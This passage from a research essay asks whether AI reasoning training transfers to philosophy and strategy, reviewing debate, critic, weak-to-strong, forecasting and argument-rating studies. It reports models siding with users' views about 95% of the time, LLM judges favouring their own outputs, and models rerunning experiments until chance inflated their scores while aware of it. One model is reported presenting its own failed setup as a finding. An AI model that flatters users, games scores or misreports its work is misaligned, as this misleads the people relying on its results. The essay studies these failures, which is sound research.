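| Mainstream views | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. The single adviser also helped the skeptics, so for them debate's advantage over the adviser was small and not statistically significant. The advantage was large for judges with mainstream views, mainly because the adviser often misled them. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they gave it up about 60% of the time. A mainstream belief about masks or vaccines evidently doesn't protect someone from a misleading argument about a particular claim.

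Rahman and colleagues also measured changes in both directions, which shows whether the judges became more discriminating.

| Confidence at the start | Debate: corrected a wrong answer | Debate: gave up a right answer | Adviser: corrected a wrong answer | Adviser: gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.5% | 11.8% | 53.6% | 40.7% |
| Moderate | 50.0% | 20.2% | 46.5% | 35.6% |
| Strong | 33.3% | 13.1% | 41.9% | 26.7% |

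Judges gave up far fewer right answers after a debate than after hearing from an adviser, and corrected wrong ones about as often. Debate therefore helped them tell right answers from wrong ones instead of just making them more cautious. But it led them to correct only a third of the wrong answers they were very confident in, which is worrying for ethics and politics, where people are often sure of their views.

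Judges also remained overconfident. Someone who always said 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25. The judges averaged 0.231 after a debate, which is only slightly better, and 0.335 after hearing from a single adviser, which is clearly worse.

The experiment doesn't show that the exchange between the debaters caused the benefit. Judges in the debate condition saw evidence for both sides, and they might have done as well by reading two separate summaries. The experiment also tests a way of presenting arguments rather than the transfer of a skill, because no one trained the debaters or judges.

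The researchers repeated the test with AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as the human judges. When it played a character with a human judge's background and beliefs, its accuracy rose to as much as 78.5%. It isn't clear why imitating someone with strong views would help. The judge was the same model as the debaters, so it may have been prone to the same errors.

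### Critics trained on planted errors

A critic looks for mistakes in one piece of work instead of choosing between two sides. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built a critic for computer programs. People inserted errors into programs and described them, so that the critic had known mistakes to find. The researchers then trained the critic by reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its critiques.

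When the critic reviewed programs with naturally occurring errors instead of planted ones, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had called flawless. Most of that data wasn't code, so at least some of the critic's ability transferred beyond the code it had trained on.

This is promising for philosophy, because a critic can point out a gap in an argument without deciding whether the conclusion is true. But the critic also reported problems that didn't exist. Teams of a person and the critic invented fewer problems than the critic alone, while catching a similar number of real ones. People could also check the critic's claims about programs more easily than they could check a complaint about an ethical premise, and the planted errors were ordinary bugs that no one had optimized to persuade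 a reader.

### Stronger persuaders and philosophical questions

Most of these experiments used persuaders that were weak by current standards. Many used fixed sentences, while others used small models or GPT-4o. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A model or a person that resists "I think the answer is B" might still be easily persuaded by such a system. GPT-5.5's rebuttals were a harder test, and the two models that faced them often gave in.

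None of these experiments tested whether training helps a model tell sound arguments from misleading ones in philosophy or long-range strategy. Yang and colleagues came closest when they gave models a short biography of a user with a stated philosophical view and asked which of two positions the models supported. After RLVR, OLMo 3 sided with the user 95% of the time, up from 90% just before RLVR and 74% after pretraining. Tülu 3 reached 92%.

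If users were evenly split on each question, a model with settled views would agree with them about half the time. An agreement rate of 95% would mean that the user's opinion decided the model's answer in about nine cases out of ten. Adopting the user's opinion is a poor way to answer philosophical questions, whatever the right answers are. But the users gave no arguments, so the test doesn't show whether the models would have been more persuaded by a good argument than by a bad one.

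## Tests on questions without an answer key

Yang and colleagues could count how often a model sided with its user on a philosophical question, but not how often it was right. To test whether training has made a model better at philosophy or strategy, researchers have to use indirect measures, such as whether its verdicts stay the same when a question is reworded or whether experts rate its arguments highly. Any of these measures can improve without the model getting closer to the truth.

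### Hiding the answers

Researchers can train a model on a subject that has an answer key without using the key, then use it to check how well the training worked. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak model in place of a fallible human teacher. The weak model labeled questions, making many mistakes, and a much stronger model trained on those labels. A second copy of the strong model trained on the correct answers, which showed how well the first copy could have done.

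If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the copy trained on correct answers 90%, and the copy trained on the weak model's labels 84%, then that last copy, the student, has recovered 80% of the gap between the other two. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% on language tasks after the training was changed to favor its own confident answers. A simpler version of the method rarely recovered more than 20% when the task was to predict which chatbot response people would prefer, which is closer to judging an essay.

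In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained models on easy questions, withheld the answers to hard ones, and then tested the models on hard questions. The models often did about as well as copies trained on hard questions. This is encouraging for subjects where people can answer the easy questions, but the easy and hard questions came from the same subjects, so the study didn't test transfer from one subject to another.

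Wen, Ankner and colleagues used no labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Their method searches for a set of answers in which none conflict and a model can predict each from the others. On several tasks, including checking solutions to school mathematics problems, training on these answers worked about as well as training on the correct ones. But the method couldn't discover an arbitrary preference, such as a liking for poems that mention the sun. It finds whatever pattern is most prominent to the model, which in mathematics is usually correctness but in ethics might be what educated people tend to say.

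*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested this worry on harder datasets. Some contained a feature more prominent than truth, and others included questions with no well-defined answer. Neither training on easy questions nor training without labels worked reliably on these datasets. Philosophy probably presents both difficulties.

Burns and colleagues also warn that pretraining text already contains people's answers to questions like those in their tests, so the student may only be recalling what it has read, even when the answers are withheld from its later training. They add that a future model may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a much weaker model. Either problem would make the method look better in a test than it would be on questions nobody has answered.

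### Waiting for the answers

Forecasts avoid much of this problem, because nobody has written down the outcome yet. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions from news articles, trained Qwen3 models on them with reinforcement learning, and tested the models on events from May to August 2025. Their 8B model matched much larger commercial models. The training also improved its calibration, or how well its confidence matched its accuracy, on general benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

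That is real transfer, and the disposition that transferred would be useful in strategy. However, the general benchmarks had answer keys, and the forecasts looked ahead by months. A model could learn that most things don't change much in a month, which is a poor guide to the next 30 years.

Developers could test forecasts over longer periods by training a model only on old text. Forethought suggests building models with strict historical cutoffs, so that researchers can test forecasting methods on questions whose answers the model doesn't know. Finnveden's Forethought essay similarly notes that developers could use highly capable models of this kind to practise long-range forecasting. For example, a model that had read nothing written after 1990 could forecast 2015, and researchers could score the forecast the same day.

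A test built from questions that have already been settled can leak the answers. If a question asks whether something will happen by 2040 and is already settled, the event has usually happened, so the model can guess "yes" just because the question is in the test. Many outcomes also depend on one another. A hundred questions about banks, house prices and unemployment in 2009 mostly test whether the model expected the financial crisis, so a model that happened to expect it would look very skilled on all of them.

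Even a perfect test of this kind would cover only part of strategy. It could show that a model predicted a war, but not that its advice on preventing one would have worked.

### Changing the wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers by changing the order of moral cases, and researchers can test models in the same way. If two wordings describe the same choice, a model that gives opposite verdicts must be wrong about one of them. So a model that reverses itself on 30% of such pairs gives the wrong verdict in at least 15% of its answers, whatever the right answers are.

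In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave several models and samples of Americans a series of moral dilemmas. Most of the models were biased toward answering "no", so a model might advise against an action when asked whether to do it, but in favor of it when asked whether to refrain. People didn't show this bias. The models also had a stronger preference than people did for doing nothing over acting. Comparisons of models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots suggested that this training caused both biases.

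The bias toward "no" is a clear error, because the two questions are about the same choice. The preference for inaction may be justified, since some philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it.

A transfer experiment could count such reversals before and after training on mathematics. Fewer reversals would be good evidence that the model had become more consistent, though a model could also be consistent by approving of everything. A model may also repeat a standard answer to a famous dilemma, so the researcher needs new cases. Some changes of wording also change the question. "Letting someone die" and "respecting their wish to die" might describe the same event, but the second adds that the person wanted to die.

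### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophers who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that a particular argument for it is bad. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test how well models judge reasoning about questions that have no accepted method for settling them. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being, and Bob objects that it breaks down when well-being is infinite. Whether or not utilitarianism is true, Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant if Alice has said she is discussing only finite cases.

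The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Experts rated how central each critique's target was to the text, how much the critique weakened that target, and whether the critique's claims were correct and clear. They also gave each critique an overall score from 0 to 1. Models then rated the same critiques.

One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

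1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored it between 0 and 0.05, because the premise only states a fact about what someone believes. A better critique, which the experts scored between 0.95 and 1, is that the second premise contains one, since saying that all her beliefs are true means, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 and called it devastating. The model had recognized a familiar kind of objection without checking whether it applied.

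Cooper and colleagues scored models by how often they ranked two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, giving more weight to errors when the expert saw a large difference between the critiques. Random ratings gave an error of 0.173, compared with 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model tested. Newer and larger models generally did better.

Thinking at length before answering made little difference, as the table shows for some of the compared pairs. The margins of error are about ±0.02.

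| Model | Error without thinking | Error with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers mostly train thinking on mathematics and programming, and that this training doesn't generalize to conceptual questions. Most of the pairs are weak evidence for this. As in the earlier test of Qwen3-32B, switching off thinking doesn't remove the training, so the comparison could miss a benefit that appears both with and without thinking. The Mistral rows are closer to a direct test, because the French company Mistral made Magistral Medium by training Mistral Medium to reason about mathematics and programming. The error fell by only 0.004, which fits the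 guess, but the margin of error also allows for a modest improvement.

The scores depend heavily on one person's judgment. Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and the next most active expert rated 211. She also rechecked her ratings where they differed most from those of the strongest models, which could have moved some of her ratings closer to theirs. A model could also score well by using style to identify who wrote a critique, because critiques written by models are disproportionately weak and long ones by the researchers are almost always strong.

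These flaws matter less if researchers test one model before and after training. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a version of the dataset this way, giving the model the same instructions both times. Most answers from one Qwen model hit the length limit mid-reasoning, so the researchers repeated the test with a limit four times as long. Otherwise, training that merely shortened the model's answers might have looked like an improvement in philosophical judgment.

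#### Questions about decision theory

Decision theory is useful for these tests because it mixes questions that have answers with questions that don't. In Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box containing a thousand dollars. An accurate predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the second box behind. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

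*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) includes questions about what each decision theory recommends in a new case, which have definite answers, and questions about which theory is right, which have no definite answer. Models that did better on the first kind tended to prefer evidential decision theory on the second.

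The result links skill on checkable questions to opinions on closely related uncheckable ones. Understanding the subject may lead a model to the better theory, or capable models may have read more of the online discussions in which evidential reasoning is popular. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. The models also differed in far more than their training on checkable problems.

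### Agreement between models

If models with different training independently reach the same conclusion, that is some evidence for it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes using several different plans for AI philosophy and trusting the answers they share. Finnveden suggests that groups with different political loyalties each train their own truth-seeking models and see whether the models converge. Agreement between opponents' models would be hard to dismiss as one side's bias.

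Agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when their errors are more independent. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of questions and are right in 84% of those cases. If they share a source for half of the questions and always give the same answer to those, they agree on 79% of all questions but are right in only 75% of those cases.

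Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors among more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

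Models may agree because developers train them on much the same text and often train one model on another's output. This problem may be worse in philosophy, where the shared text includes the same famous papers and popular opinions. Researchers could estimate the effect of shared training on checkable questions and discount agreement in philosophy accordingly, but they would have to assume that the effect is the same in both. A more reliable method would be to remove a topic such as Newcomb's problem from the pretraining text of several models, train them in different ways, and check whether they still reach the same view. This would be expensive because researchers would have to pretrain each model again.

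### Models as judges

Expert ratings are slow (Cooper and colleagues typically took 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique), so developers often use LLM judges instead. Some of these judges prefer their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that a model's preference for its own summaries grew as they trained it to recognize them.

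A model may also prefer its own work because that work is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguished this from bias in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using questions with answer keys. Strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But they were still prone to prefer their own answers when they were wrong, and thinking before judging reduced this tendency without removing it.

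An essay on free will has no answer key that could separate better reasoning from a change in style. If mathematics training changes a model's style and the judge is a model from the same family, the judge may give the new style higher scores even if the philosophy is no better. Researchers should use judges from other families, but errors shared across families limit how much this helps. It is safer to have experts grade a random sample of the essays and to check whether the judge is biased toward any of the copies of the model being compared.

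### What frontier models get wrong

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tested six AI models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. AI models have proved major mathematical theorems, so one might expect them to manage an ordinary research job if reasoning skill transferred easily. Graded by hand, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

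In an earlier round of 11 tasks drawn from real work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A competent researcher with the same data would have suspected the setup. The models attempting the 11 tasks generally did better on clearly defined work such as programming than on work that called for judgment.

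*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) seems to contradict this. It tested how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed second model wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each problem, meaning it typically reached the same score with less than half the computing time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but lies entirely above 1, the human level.

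The two results are compatible because the TasteVal problems could be scored automatically, while much of Epoch's work can't be. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that a program could grade in a few minutes with little noise, so a model could try an idea and find out whether it worked.

The researchers also hid the scoring method on four of the problems, which comes close to testing whether the models' skills transfer to questions without an answer key. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models sensibly built their own tests, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the hidden score poorly. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts had also worked with the score visible, so the models may have done no worse than people would have without it.

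Some weaknesses appeared even when there was a score. The best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a worse case, in which two models had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The better model achieved 15% of that method's gains. Both repeated nearly identical runs until they got a better score by luck, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their results. They understood how noise can mislead but lacked the disposition to avoid exploiting it, and more training on mathematics wouldn't obviously change that.

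#### Why uneven scores don't settle the question

These tests don't show that the models' mathematical skill failed to transfer to research, because they measured the models only after training. Suppose that RLVR raises a model's mathematics score from 50% to 95% and its research score from 40% to 65%. Training has added 25 points to the research score, even though the gap between the two scores has grown from 10 points to 30. Someone who saw only the final scores might wrongly conclude that training hadn't helped with research.

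Models also perform unevenly across subjects that do have verifiable answers. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Software can be checked too, so a model's weaker result in a subject doesn't show that the subject's answers can't be verified.

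Epoch's tasks also require more than reasoning. A model that doesn't know the organisation's taste in charts will fail a design task however well it reasons. When Fable 5.1 became good enough at basic charts, Epoch dropped that task from the test and began using the model for the work. The remaining tasks are in the test partly because models still fail them.

The TasteVal result can't show that transfer succeeded, either, because only the companies know what their models were trained on. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet train models directly to choose experiments. If so, the rapid improvement would be a by-product of other training, which would be impressive transfer.

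### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train copies of one model in different ways, then test them all on subjects increasingly far from their training. The starting model should already converse well, so that researchers don't mistake learning to finish an answer for learning to reason. Every copy would get the same number of prompts and amount of compute, and the researchers would repeat each kind of training several times because results can vary between runs by chance.

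| Copy | Training |
|---|---|
| Control | Rewards for a complete answer in the right format, whether or not it is correct |
| Technical | Mathematics and programming, with an automatic check |
| Broad | Mathematics, medicine, law exams and resolved forecasts, with an answer key |
| Broad with arguments | The same questions, but a strong model first argues for an answer, which is right half the time |
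| Resistance only | The same, but the strong model always argues for a wrong answer |
| Philosophy | Philosophical arguments that experts have rated |

None of the copies except the last would practise on philosophy. All of them would then judge arguments in five settings:

1. New questions from the subjects they trained on.
2. Checkable subjects that no copy trained on, such as chemistry and accounting.
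3. Political and strategic forecasts that come due after the training ends.
4. Arguments in ethics and long-range strategy that contain a known flaw or none.
5. New philosophical arguments that a panel of experts grades without knowing the models' verdicts.

In each setting, half of the arguments would be sound and half misleading. Writers would produce them in pairs that differ in a single step, for example by letting a key word change its meaning in one version. They would write the same number of pairs for each side of every dispute, and a strong model would polish both versions until ordinary readers found them equally convincing. Length, style and the judge's own opinion of the conclusion would then not help it identify the sound arguments. In the fourth setting, the labels would indicate only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, since nobody can certify the moral premises.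 Logicians would label each argument independently, and the researchers would discard any that the logicians disagreed on.

The main result would be the change in d′ compared with the control. With 1,000 arguments of each kind in a setting, and a judge about as good as the one in the earlier example, chance could shift the difference between two copies by about 0.16 either way, which is small enough to detect a moderate improvement. Changes in the criterion would show whether a copy had only become more suspicious. The researchers would also test the control with an instruction to check every step, to measure how much of any gain developers could get without training.

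The explanations discussed so far predict different results.

| Explanation | Untrained checkable subjects | Known flaws in ethics | Philosophy graded by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning is one general skill | Technical and broad copies both improve | Both improve | Both improve |
| Skills transfer only where methods are shared | Broad copies improve more | Broad copies improve, the technical copy hardly does | Broad copies improve a little |
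| Philosophy needs a different ability | Both improve | Both may improve, because the flaws are logical | Only the philosophy copy improves, if any does |
| Training mostly elicits old skills | The instructed control nearly catches up | It nearly catches up | It nearly catches up |
| Training mostly adds suspicion | More arguments flagged, d′ unchanged | The same | The same |

Davidson's proposal also predicts that the copy that practised on both right and wrong arguments will beat the broad copy trained without a persuader. If the two did equally well, practice against misleading arguments would add nothing to ordinary practice at getting answers right. The resistance-only copy should catch the largest number of misleading arguments but have a poor d′, as it did in the experiment by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues. If it didn't, the test arguments would probably be too easy.

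The pattern across the five settings would be more informative than any single result. If the broad copy's advantage in d′ were 0.6 on new questions from its own subjects, 0.5 in chemistry, 0.45 on forecasts and 0.4 on flaws in ethics, a developer would have reason to expect some benefit on arguments that nobody can label. If the advantage fell from 0.6 to 0.1 as soon as the subject changed, relying on it in ethics would be reckless. The hardest result to interpret would be a large gain on known flaws with no gain in the experts' grades. Either the copies would still lack the judgment that philosophy needs, as Dai suspects, or they would have stopped making mistakes that the experts still make, and the experts' grades would not reflect that improvement.
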